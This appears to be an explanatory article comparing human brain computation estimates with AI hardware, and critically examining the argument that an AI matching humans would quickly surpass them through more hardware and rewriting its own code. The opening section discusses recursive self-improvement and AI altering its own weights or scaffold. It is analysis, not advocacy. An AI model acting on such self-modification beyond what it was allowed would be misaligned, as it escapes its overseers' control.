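# Comparing the computational limits of humans and AI: operations per second, fixed resources and access to one's own code

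## The comparison and the argument built on it

Comparisons of the computing capacity of humans and artificial intelligence (AI) set an estimate of the operations per second that would do the work of a human brain beside the number that a computer performs. Researchers have drawn such comparisons since at least the 1960s, often to guess when a machine could do what a person does. The same comparison also opens a longer argument, about what would happen after that point. In its usual form the argument runs:

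1. A human brain performs about 10^16 operations per second (a one followed by sixteen zeros, or ten million billion).
2. A person can neither enlarge that capacity nor rewrite the brain's design.
3. An AI system can run on more hardware whenever someone supplies it.
4. An AI system can read its own program and change it.
5. Therefore, once an AI system matches humans, it will soon pass them.

The argument doesn't depend on the figure of 10^16. LessWrong's *AI advantages*, a reference entry on a forum about reasoning and AI, argues without it that more processing power would let an AI think faster or about more things at once, and that access to its source code would let it change the way it thinks. The figure adds a rough date, because it estimates how much hardware a machine might need before the rest of the argument could apply to it.

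### Where the argument comes from

The British mathematician I. J. Good reached this conclusion earlier, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that such a machine could design even better ones, and that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

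Good's reasoning starts from a machine already far beyond any human. The five-step argument starts lower, from a machine that only matches humans, and something has to carry it across the gap. Good offered a guess: if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, then it was fairly probable that one costing twice as much would be ultraintelligent. He gave no derivation for the factor of two. He also remarked that a machine could gradually improve itself "by acquiring new equipment", which is an early version of the hardware premise. (He thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century.)

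Later writers supplied the missing reasons. Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec wrote about hardware, as did Bostrom (1998) in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued the point about source code. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, presented the two premises together, with the condition that a mind must understand its own architecture before it can tell which changes are sensible.

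In a commentary on Sotala's paper for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher pointed out that Good's argument rests on an unstated premise that the machine must be better than people at everything that designing intelligent machines requires. People already have human-level intelligence, and they have not set off an intelligence explosion. Danaher thought the list of advantages made a reasonable case that machines would be superior in many respects, but an incomplete case for an explosion, because the advantages must also improve the machines' ability to design further machines.

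A machine that only matches a person may still have an advantage, though, because it can be copied. As Sotala noted, copying a digital mind requires only access to the hardware that runs it, whereas a new human researcher takes two or three decades to raise and educate. A thousand copies of a competent AI engineer would be a large research department. Whether that is enough for "soon" depends on how much extra workers would speed up research, and neither the brain figure nor the source-code premise settles that.

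### What counts as an operation

A neuron, or nerve cell, receives signals mostly on branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own along a longer fibre, the axon. At rest, the inside of the cell has a slightly negative voltage compared with the fluid outside. Incoming signals push this voltage up or down, and if it rises past a threshold, the cell fires. Channels in its membrane open, charged atoms flow through, and a pulse called a nerve impulse, which lasts about a thousandth of a second, travels down the axon. The size of the pulse hardly varies, so a neuron signals stronger input by firing more often.

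A synapse is the junction between one neuron and the next. At most synapses, an impulse causes the end of the axon to release a chemical, which drifts across a very narrow gap and nudges the voltage of the receiving cell up or down. The size of the nudge depends on the strength of the synapse, and much of learning consists of changes in these strengths. A human brain has somewhat under a hundred billion neurons, many of them with thousands of synapses each.

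When people speak of a brain "operation", they most often mean a synaptic event, which is the arrival of one impulse at one synapse. A figure such as 10^16 typically comes from multiplying the number of synapses by a firing rate. The total depends on which unit is counted. Ralph Merkle's *Brain limits* also counts the jumps of an impulse along each millimetre of nerve fibre, and separately counts additions of signals, of which the brain performs fewer.

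A computer's speed is usually measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers. Older texts often use millions of instructions per second instead, and Sotala warned that no reliable conversion exists between the two. A reader comparing a brain figure from one source with a machine figure from another should therefore check the units first.

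A synaptic event and a FLOP are treated as exchangeable because a synapse works roughly like a connection in an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems. Such a network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a number called its weight. To compute a unit's output, the chip multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection and adds up the results, so each connection requires one multiplication and one addition. Similarly, a synaptic event passes on one impulse, scaled by the strength of the synapse. But this similarity doesn't make the two equivalent. Reproducing what a real synapse does might take many FLOPs, or a computer might be able to reach the brain's results in fewer steps than the brain takes.

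For this reason, careful writers treat the figure for the brain as an estimate of what would be enough. In a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Joseph Carlsmith assumed that a sufficiently powerful computer could in principle perform any cognitive task that a brain can, and asked how powerful it would have to be. A brain scan can't directly provide that number. Good had already noticed one reason a raw count of operations could mislead. Neurons are unreliable, so part of the brain's activity may be redundancy, and a machine built of reliable parts might need far fewer operations.

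Writers often mix this count with a comparison of speeds. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares transistors that switch billions of times per second with neurons that fire at most about a hundred times per second. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* quotes a similar passage from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which compares 200 firings per second with a microprocessor's two billion cycles per second, a ratio of ten million. These ratios measure serial speed, meaning how fast steps that must follow one another can go. They leave out how much happens in parallel, which is a strength of the brain.

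Good expected computers to pulse perhaps a million times faster than the brain, but concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would probably still need a vast number of parts working in parallel. The forum discussion *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* likewise argues that current language models need so much arithmetic for each word that a chip's clock speed is a poor guide to how fast they think. A comparison that starts from the 10^16 figure is about total operations, so a ratio of clock speeds cannot replace it.

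### The parts of an AI system

To train a language model, a program feeds the network a stretch of text, compares the network's prediction of the next token (a unit of text, about three quarters of an English word) with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this across trillions of tokens on thousands of accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, ordinarily leaves the weights unchanged. The chips carry out the multiplications and additions that turn the input text into new tokens, one after another. A brain has no such division between training and running, because its synapses keep changing while it works.

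Training compute is a total, measured in FLOP, while the brain estimate is a rate, measured in FLOP/s. The estimate is most naturally compared with the rate at which an AI system runs. Comparing it with training compute requires multiplying it by a length of time. Thirty years is nearly a billion seconds, so a brain performing 10^16 operations per second would perform about 10^25 in that time. Still, the hardware needed to train a system is related to the hardware needed to run it, as Carlsmith observed in the report for Open Philanthropy. The foundation wanted a brain estimate partly as an input to forecasts of when training various kinds of AI would become feasible.

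"Its own program" in the fourth step could mean the source code, the weights or the scaffold of a current system. The source code is the text that programmers write to train and run the model. The code for the network itself can be only a few thousand lines long, and it contains nothing the model has learned. What the model has learned is stored in the weights, which are billions of numbers set by training and not chosen by any programmer. The scaffold is an ordinary program around the model that gives it instructions, lets it use tools such as a web browser, and stores notes for it between tasks.

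The source-code premise took shape with simpler, hand-written programs in mind. LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines Yudkowsky's term "seed AI" as a general AI that improves itself by recursively rewriting its own source code without human intervention. The idea is natural for a program whose methods of reasoning are written out line by line, because anyone who can read the code can see how the program thinks and change that by editing it. An earlier wording of the LessWrong entry conceded that this kind of self-improvement might be much harder for some architectures, including neural networks.

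Today's leading AI systems are neural networks. Good came closer to predicting this than many later writers did. He assumed that the first ultraintelligent machine would incorporate an artificial neural net and learn from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does, so his argument, unlike the five-step version, didn't depend on a machine reading its own code. A language model's source code shows how it was trained, but almost nothing about why it gives one answer rather than another. The model could rewrite its scaffold like any other program, but to change what it has learned, it would have to alter its weights, usually through more training, which takes hardware and time.

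### What kind of claim each premise makes

The brain figure is uncertain. Sotala collected estimates ranging from 10^11 to 10^14 FLOP/s for running a mind, and from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s for emulating a particular brain in detail in real time. An error in this figure changes the date at which hardware becomes sufficient but doesn't affect the other premises. If the computing power a given sum buys doubles every two years, a figure a thousand times too low puts the date about twenty years too early, because a factor of a thousand is about ten doublings.

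The claim that people cannot enlarge or rewrite their brains is about biology, and how much it matters depends on whether AI is compared with one person or a group. One person's brain is confined to a skull of fixed volume, but a laboratory of a hundred people with computers does not have the limits of one brain. An advanced AI system would more likely compete with the laboratory than with one person.

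Part of the hardware premise is obviously true, since software can run on more chips if someone provides them. The rest depends on trends in the number of chips, their price and the electricity available to power them, and those trends could change. Much also depends on whether extra chips make a system more capable or only allow more copies of it.

The fourth premise depends on how the system is built, which of its own parts it can access, and whether it has the skill to improve them. It may hold for one system and fail for another with the same hardware, so a count of operations cannot support or refute it.

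Some recent versions of the argument drop several of these premises. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that once AI systems can do all the work of AI research, better software alone could bring faster and faster progress on a constant stock of hardware. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* adds feedback through better chip technology and greater chip production. None of these kinds of feedback requires a mind to rewrite itself. AI systems only need to improve AI systems, with the improved ones doing the next round, which is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense. The conclusion could therefore hold even if the doubts about source code are correct, but rapid hardware progress is not enough to establish it.

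A reader can judge such an argument part by part, starting with the count of operations, because a mistake in the unit carries into every later figure.

1. Estimate the operations per second that would suffice for a brain's work, say what counts as an operation, and give a range.
2. Count the operations of a particular AI system in the same unit, with running kept apart from training, and put the two side by side.
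3. Find out which human limits are really fixed, and whether they bind one person or also people who work together with tools.
4. Project how far the system's hardware can grow, given chips, power and money.
5. Establish what the system can change: source code, weights, scaffold, or some mixture.
6. Look for measurements of whether AI work of this kind speeds up AI development. Access to a program is no evidence of an ability to improve it.
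7. Test whether growth and self-improvement together lead to the conclusion. The crux is whether each round of improvement helps the next one by more than the remaining problems get harder.

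## Estimating how many operations per second a brain performs

Published estimates for the human brain range from about 10^12 to 10^43 operations per second. Estimates based on impulses at synapses fall in the lower part of that range, and those based on the operations needed to simulate every molecule fall at the top. The estimates differ mainly because writers counted different things for different purposes, and little because they disagree about the brain itself. Interpreting an estimate therefore requires knowing which events it includes and how often the writer assumed they happen.

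### Counting synaptic events

The most common method multiplies a synapse count by a firing rate. In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, Merkle (1989) multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses per second to get 10^16 synaptic events per second. This is the simplest way to get the figure in the five-step argument.

Bostrom assumed that the brain has 10^11 neurons, each with 5,000 synapses, and that each synapse receives 100 signals per second carrying 5 bits each. The product is 2.5×10^17 bits per second, which he rounded to 10^17. He called these operations, but they are bits arriving at synapses, so the figure comparable to Merkle's is the number of signals, 5×10^16 per second. Bostrom treated 10^17 as roughly an upper bound. Large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise, which suggests a lot of redundancy, and he remarked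 that his inputs looked too high rather than too low.

Ray Kurzweil added a factor to the same product in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections each and 100 transactions per second at each connection, which gave 10^16 transactions per second. He then allowed 1,000 calculations per transaction, to account for signals interacting inside a neuron instead of simply adding up, and reached 10^19 calculations per second.

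AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses much lower inputs: 1.8×10^14 to 3.2×10^14 synapses and 0.1 to 2 impulses per second. Multiplying the low values gives 1.8×10^13 synaptic events per second, and multiplying the high values gives 6.4×10^14. Merkle's total is 16 to 560 times larger.

| Estimate | Synapses | Impulses per second at each | Further factor | Result per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
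| Merkle | 10^15 | 10 | none | 10^16 synaptic events |
| Bostrom | 5×10^14 | 100 | 5 bits per signal | 2.5×10^17 bits |
| Kurzweil | 10^14 | 100 | 1,000 calculations per event | 10^19 calculations |
| AI Impacts | 1.8 to 3.2×10^14 | 0.1 to 2 | none | 1.8×10^13 to 6.4×10^14 synaptic events |

Most of the gap comes from the firing rate. Merkle's and AI Impacts' synapse counts differ by a factor of 3 to 6, while their firing rates differ by a factor of 5 to 100. Carlsmith (2020) collected the evidence on rates in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Some neurons can fire more than 100 times per second at their fastest, but recordings from living brains suggest that they usually fire between 0.01 and 10 times per second, so an estimate that uses 100 treats a maximum as an average. Even the recorded rates may be too high, because electrodes detect active cells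 more readily than quiet ones. In 2003, Peter Lennie used the brain's energy consumption to estimate that neurons in the cortex fire about 0.16 times per second on average. He also estimated that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

The synapse count is also uncertain, because synapses are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death. Most estimates fall between 10^14 and 10^15.

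For the lower total, AI Impacts used the firing rate of neurons as a stand-in for how often synapses carry impulses, because nobody had managed to determine the latter, as Grace (2015) explained in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*. If fast-firing neurons have more synapses than slow ones, the true total is higher than this method suggests.

### Scaling up from the retina

Another approach ignores synapses and starts with a part of the nervous system whose job a computer can already do. It works out how much computation that job takes, then scales up to the whole brain. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, used the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye that detects edges and movement before signals reach the rest of the brain. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina sends out about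 a million such detections at a time, one for each fibre of the optic nerve, about ten times per second. Matching it would therefore take 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so Moravec estimated the whole brain's capacity at 10^14 instructions per second.

His estimate depends heavily on scaling by volume. He also put the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neurons would have given 10^12 operations per second.

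Merkle scaled from the retina to the whole brain by number of neurons. He allowed 100 additions for each fibre of the optic nerve, repeated 100 times per second, which gave the retina 10^10 operations per second, ten times Moravec's figure. He then multiplied by 100 to 10,000, because his source put the number of neurons in the brain between 10^10 and 10^12, and got 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second for the brain. He considered this good agreement with Moravec. But the top of his range matches Moravec's result only because his higher figure for the retina makes up for a multiplier smaller than Moravec's.

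Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, checked his estimate for the brain against chess. He rated the special-purpose chips of Deep Blue, the machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, at 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his figure for a brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and took that as support for his estimate. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a thousandth would have sounded just as plausible.

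A more basic limitation is that 10^14 instructions per second allows only 1,000 per second for each neuron. Moravec agreed that this is probably too little to simulate a real neuron. He assumed very efficient programs that imitate what groups of a thousand neurons do together. Programmers had such a program for edge detection, but not for most of what the brain does, and Bostrom suspected that they might find the others only after building human-level AI by some less efficient route. Even for the retina, the computation needed depends on how closely the program must match what the retina does. According to Carlsmith, some neural networks that predict the firing of retinal cells in detail use 10 million FLOP/s or more per cell, whereas Moravec allowed about 1,000 instructions per second for each fibre.

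Kurzweil's other figure, 10^16 calculations per second, belongs with this approach because it is his estimate for reproducing what every region of the brain does, without copying how the neurons do it. Carlsmith lists two examples from the same book. One scales up a simulation of how the brain locates sounds and arrives at 10^14. The other starts from a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, which took about 10,000 calculations per second per neuron, and arrives at 10^15 for the whole brain. Kurzweil's 10^16 leaves a tenfold margin above the higher estimate.

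Merkle's 10^16 and Kurzweil's 10^16 don't confirm each other, because Merkle counted biological events, while Kurzweil estimated the computation needed to run software that nobody has written. Kurzweil's larger figure includes 10^16 transactions, but this doesn't confirm Merkle's estimate either. Kurzweil assumed a tenth as many synapses as Merkle and a firing rate ten times higher, and the two differences cancel.

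### Working back from energy

Merkle also estimated the brain's operations per second from its power supply. A brain consumes about 25 watts, which he rounded down to 10 because much of that power isn't used for computing. Many nerve fibres have an insulating sheath with gaps about a millimetre apart, and an impulse jumps from gap to gap. Each jump discharges and recharges a stretch of membrane, which behaves like a capacitor. The energy stored in a capacitor is half its capacitance times the voltage squared. With 9×10^-13 farads and 0.11 volts, that comes to about 5×10^-15 joules, so 10 watts can power at most 2×10^15 jumps per second.

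To turn jumps into synaptic events, Merkle needed the distance between synapses. He noted that a person can recognise an image in about a tenth of a second, which leaves time for at most 100 synapses in a row. The signal travels about 100 millimetres in that time, so he assumed one synapse per millimetre. This is the weakest step in the calculation, because it counts only the synapses that a signal crosses one after another, and an axon also branches and contacts many cells in parallel. From his three methods, Merkle concluded that the brain performs between 10^13 and 10^16 operations per second, though some people cite only the upper figure.

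*Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) reports a similar energy budget by the physicist Karlheinz Meier. Meier allowed one impulse per second for each of 10^11 neurons, at 10^-10 joules per impulse, and one event per second at each of 10^15 synapses, at 10^-14 joules per event. The impulses and the synaptic events take 10 watts each, which adds up to the 20 watts that a brain uses. A brain therefore has enough power for 10^15 synaptic events per second. At the same energy per event, Merkle's 10^16 would take 100 watts.

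Physics sets a much higher limit. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this is 3×10^-21 joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7×10^21 bits per second. Sandberg arrived at 1.6×10^22 because he used 1.3×10^-21 joules as the energy per erasure, less than half of what the formula gives. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) puts the limit at about 3.5×10^20 erasures per joule at 300 kelvin, which also gives 7×10^21 per second at 20 watts.

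This ceiling is a poor guide to what the brain does. Sandberg used a simple model of neurons to estimate that the brain loses about one bit of information per impulse, or 10^11 bits per second, which is about eleven orders of magnitude below the ceiling. The limit also applies to erased bits, not FLOPs. On ordinary chips, one FLOP involves many bit operations, and a computer that erased no bits could in principle avoid the limit.

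### Counting messages instead of arithmetic

AI Impacts chose its synapse count to compare how fast brains and computers move information. In large computers, this often takes more effort than arithmetic, and the brain also uses much of its energy and tissue to carry signals. The traversed edges per second (TEPS) benchmark has a computer search a huge random network and counts the links, or edges, it follows per second. A brain can't run the benchmark, but it is itself a network whose links carry signals, so AI Impacts counted each impulse at a synapse as one traversed edge. This gives the brain 1.8×10^13 to 6.4×10^14 TEPS.

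This estimate works best as a minimum, because a computer that simulated the brain down to individual impulses would have to follow at least that many links per second, and more if the exact timing of impulses carries information. An advantage of this method is that impulses are fairly easy to define and count, while nobody knows what a unit of arithmetic would be in a brain.

AI Impacts also converted the result into FLOP/s. Carlsmith reports that it found a small sample of computers managed about 1.7 billion traversed edges for every trillion FLOPs, or roughly 600 FLOPs per edge. Applied to the brain, this ratio gives 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s, hundreds of times the number of synaptic events per second on which the estimate is based. The factor of 600 comes from supercomputers, which can do far more arithmetic than they need for following links, and a brain need not have the same balance.

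### Carlsmith's review

Carlsmith made the most thorough attempt to bring these methods together. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform the brain's tasks: the mechanistic method (model the brain's signalling), the functional method (scale up from a part that computers can imitate), the limit method (apply Landauer's principle to the brain's energy use) and the communication method. He relied mainly on the mechanistic method, which has three components.

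The first is the effect of an impulse at a synapse. Carlsmith assumed 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 impulses per second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second. In the simplest case, each event takes one FLOP, because the computer only has to add the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving neuron. An impulse either arrives or doesn't, so there is nothing to multiply. He allowed up to 100 FLOPs per event to cover complications such as the changing flow of charged atoms in the milliseconds after an impulse, for which the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar had allowed 40. The synapses therefore need 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

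The second component is each neuron's "decision" to fire. There are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, which suggests that this part should be cheap. But a simulation may have to update every neuron hundreds or thousands of times per second, whether or not anything arrives, and that makes up the difference. The cost depends on the model of the neuron:

| Model of the neuron | Cost per neuron | Cost for 10^11 neurons |
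|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial network | 1 FLOP every 10 milliseconds | 10^13 FLOP/s |
| Izhikevich's simplified model | 13 FLOPs per millisecond | about 10^15 FLOP/s |
| Hodgkin–Huxley equations for the flow of charge through the membrane | 120 FLOPs per tenth of a millisecond | about 10^17 FLOP/s |

Carlsmith thought the Hodgkin–Huxley equations were probably more than the task requires. Simpler models often predict the firing of real neurons fairly well, and artificial networks do impressive things with even simpler units. He also pointed to a circuit of about 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and their relatives that drives rhythmic muscle movements. Very different settings of its neurons and synapses produce nearly the same rhythm, so a copy wouldn't have to match every detail. He used 10^17 as a high-end figure for this component too.

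The third component is learning. Some of the changes are so rare that they hardly affect the total. One study found that mice replaced only 3 to 5 percent of the tiny outgrowths on their dendrites in two weeks. Changes in synapse strength happen faster. Several experts compared them to the standard way of training artificial networks, in which a learning step roughly doubles the computation needed to run the network. Some more elaborate training methods would need vastly more computation, but Carlsmith found nobody who argued that the brain uses them.

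Adding these up, he found it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is enough. This assumes that the brain's other signals, such as those from glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and from chemicals that spread widely through the tissue, don't add a comparable amount. He gave the other methods less weight. Estimates from the visual cortex suggested to him that the range isn't much too low. He also thought the brain was unlikely to need more than the energy limit allows, although he didn't consider that argument conclusive.

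Overall, he judged that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough for the task, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance it requires more than 10^21. Both estimates assume the right software, which he said might be very hard to create.

These probabilities are the judgment of one careful person. Carlsmith trained as a philosopher, and he warned that the experts he talked to may have leaned towards low figures. Neuroscience also offers little to test his estimates against. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like a real one across a wide range of situations. Computing power isn't the obstacle, so it remains unclear how much detail matters.

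Carlsmith's figures estimate how many operations per second would be enough to do what the brain does. They are not minimums or equivalents. He compared his task to looking at an old bridge to judge whether a pile of bricks would be big enough for a new one. Studying the old bridge can show that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but not that 50,000 would be too few. And if the old bridge is made of steel, there is no clear answer to how many bricks it is "equivalent" to.

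### The case for higher numbers

The strongest scientific reason to expect a higher figure is that a neuron may do more than add up its inputs. Its dendrites can produce their own impulses, and two signals that arrive close together on the same branch can have a different effect from two that arrive far apart. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites fired five to ten times as often as the cell body.

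In a study that Carlsmith read as a 2020 preprint, David Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to copy the behaviour of a detailed computer model of one neuron from the cortex. To predict its impulses to the millisecond, they needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. Carlsmith calculated that this network performs about 10 million multiplications and as many additions per millisecond, or 2×10^10 FLOP/s. At that rate, 10^11 neurons would require 2×10^21 FLOP/s, two million times his central figure. Most of the difficulty came from one type of receptor, called NMDA, whose effect lasts unusually long and depends on the voltage around it. When the researchers removed it from the neuron model, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

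Carlsmith gave several reasons to doubt that the brain needs 10^21 FLOP/s. The seven-layer network is enough to copy the model neuron, but Beniaguev and colleagues themselves thought that a much smaller one might do. Earlier researchers had copied other detailed model neurons quite closely by simpler means. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues explained 94 percent of the variation in one with a two-layer network, and in 2018 Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues predicted a neuron's voltage with above 90 percent accuracy using a single nonlinear step. These results don't settle the matter, because neither group had to predict individual impulses to the millisecond, but it isn't clear that the brain needs such precision. It keeps working despite noise that shifts the timing of its impulses, and Carlsmith guessed that in many cases only their average rate matters.

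A system that takes a lot of computation to predict also can't necessarily do that much computation itself. A hurricane, for example, takes a supercomputer to forecast but can't do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing what a neuron can do by teaching a single living one to recognise handwritten digits, as a network of this size can. Success would be very strong evidence for the high figures. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Carlsmith, was very sceptical that the experiment would succeed.

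Dario Amodei, then another of the report's advisers, gave a more general reply based on the shape of dendrites. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs, at one FLOP each, and then applies one nonlinear operation that takes 10 FLOPs. The total is 1,010 FLOPs. If the neuron instead has ten dendritic branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and applies its own nonlinear operation before the cell body combines the results, the total rises only to 1,120. Because dendrites branch like a tree, there can't be more nonlinear operations than inputs, so even the extreme case takes only about 11 times as many FLOPs as the simple neuron.

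The argument has a gap, which Carlsmith acknowledged. It compares two neurons that the computer updates equally often. His own estimate for synapses counts operations only when an impulse arrives, and a synapse may receive less than one impulse per second on average. If the computer had to recalculate a hundred or a thousand branches every millisecond, whether or not impulses arrived, the total could rise a hundredfold or a thousandfold. Most of his range would still be below 10^21, but the central estimate would rise considerably. The dispute over dendrites may well matter more than any remaining uncertainty about synapse counts.

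In 2015, Tim Dettmers estimated about 10^21 FLOP/s by counting possible computations in dendrites and other parts of the neuron. The tree argument also applies to his figure, to the extent that it depends on dendrites. Others have reached 10^21 by treating proteins, or the microtubules that give cells their shape, as computing elements. Those estimates need evidence that the activity of individual molecules affects what a person can do.

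Estimates based on simulating the brain are also high. A team at IBM estimated in 2009 that simulating a human brain in real time would take more than 10^18 FLOP/s, and the neuroscientist Henry Markram has put a simulation of its molecules at about 4×10^29. The highest published figure, 10^43, comes from a rough table by Sandberg and Bostrom and is for simulating the random behaviour of single molecules. Part of the increase comes from updating synapses that have received no signal. A program that updates each of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses every millisecond performs 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, although only a tiny fraction of those synapses have received anything. The rest comes from details that scientists include to learn how the brain works, but that an AI system could leave out.

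### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, propose a much higher figure of 6.24×10^18 FLOP/s. They simulated small groups of neurons arranged on a sphere and found that different starting conditions led to different long-lasting patterns of activity. They treat such patterns as the brain's way of storing and processing information, and derive the brain's capacity from an architecture built out of these spheres rather than by counting impulses at synapses. Much of their analysis uses spheres of only five or ten neurons, so applying it to a whole brain is a very large extrapolation.

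They also argue that the figure is reasonable because it would make the brain up to 79 percent efficient by Landauer's principle. But the principle can only rule out figures that are too high, so it doesn't support a figure just because it falls below the limit. Such high efficiency is also hard to reconcile with the energy that neurons are known to use. By Merkle's calculation, moving one impulse by one millimetre takes over a million times the minimum energy needed to erase a bit.

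Sharma's 2026 preprint uses 10^16 FLOP/s per brain, with a range of 10^15 to 10^17, to express the world's computing capacity in numbers of brains. The figure comes from earlier reviews, so it isn't new evidence, and it counts each synaptic event as one FLOP. Sharma says that counting only the impulses that cross synapses gives the low end of the range. With AI Impacts' inputs, that count would fall below the range.

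### Choosing a figure and spotting a misused one

Which figure to use depends on the question:

| Question | Reasonable figure |
|---|---|
| How much arithmetic would be enough for human tasks, given the right software? | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, with 10^15 as a central guess |
| How many impulses arrive at synapses? | 2×10^13 to 6×10^14 synaptic events per second |
| How much would it take to simulate a brain neuron by neuron? | around 10^18 FLOP/s, more with greater detail |
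| What is the most that physics allows on 20 watts at body temperature? | about 7×10^21 erased bits per second |

The first row is usually the relevant one for comparisons with AI systems. It is best to use the whole range in the calculation, because a conclusion that holds at 10^15 but fails at 10^17 depends on a guess about which figure is right. It would also be misleading to compare Carlsmith's figures with a computer's speed at 64-bit arithmetic, because he thought 8-bit numbers would be accurate enough for a synapse.

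The most common misuse of these estimates is to change the unit without saying so. One writer multiplies the number of synapses by a firing rate and gets 10^16 events per second, then a later writer reports 10^16 FLOP/s without stating the assumption that each event takes one FLOP. Other warning signs are a firing rate of 100 per second and a list of estimates that agree because they share a method. Carlsmith noted that most estimates based on synapse counts differ only in their inputs, so if the method is wrong, all of those estimates are wrong.

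Brain figures can also make an argument circular, because the conclusion may depend almost entirely on the figure assumed. Sharma divides the assumed 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s by 20 watts, compares the result with an assumed 10^12 FLOPs per joule for current AI hardware, and concludes that the brain is roughly 30 to 3,000 times as energy-efficient. If the brain figure were 2×10^13 FLOP/s, the same division would give 10^12 FLOPs per joule, and the brain's advantage would disappear.

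Finally, a figure in FLOP/s leaves out memory and the speed at which data can move. When Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synapse strengths, so his program regenerated the brain's wiring at every time step. A computer could reach even the highest FLOP/s estimate in the table and still be unable to match a brain. This is one reason to be wary of "brain-equivalents" as a unit. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) considered measuring future AI populations by their total computation but mainly counted individual systems, partly because it is hard to know what different totals of computation mean.

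By these standards, the first premise of the five-step argument is too strong. Nobody has shown that a brain performs 10^16 operations per second, and the best current inputs give fewer synaptic events per second than that. It would be more defensible to say that a computer with 10^16 FLOP/s, enough memory and the right software could probably do what a human brain does.

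## Counting an AI system's operations and setting them beside the brain's

Engineers design chips and can count the operations they perform, but "an AI" may mean an accelerator, a running model or the training run that produced the model. The result of a comparison with the brain depends heavily on which of these the writer counts.

### One accelerator

A chip's peak rate is the number of operations it would perform per second if its arithmetic circuits never had to wait for anything. The rate depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number, because shorter numbers need smaller circuits and take less time to move. NVIDIA, the largest maker of accelerators, lists these peaks, among others, for its current Rubin chip:

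| Number format | Peak FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| 64-bit | 3.3×10^13 |
| 32-bit | 1.3×10^14 |
| 16-bit (BF16) | 4×10^15 |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 1.75×10^16 |
| 4-bit (NVFP4), dense | 3.5×10^16 |
| 4-bit (NVFP4), sparse | 5×10^16 |

The highest figure is 1,500 times the lowest. A brain estimate of 10^16 falls between the 16-bit and 8-bit rows, so a writer can truthfully claim that a single chip exceeds the brain or falls short of it, depending on which row they use.

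"Sparse" in the last row means that the rate includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Skipping helps only if enough of the numbers are zero and they follow a suitable pattern. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) starts from an advertised 16-bit rate of 3.6×10^17 FLOP/s for an earlier NVIDIA system, a rack of 72 chips. Dividing by 72, and then by two to exclude the skipped multiplications, gives 2.5×10^15 FLOP/s for each chip. Dense figures, which exclude skipped work, are safer to use unless the model uses sparsity.

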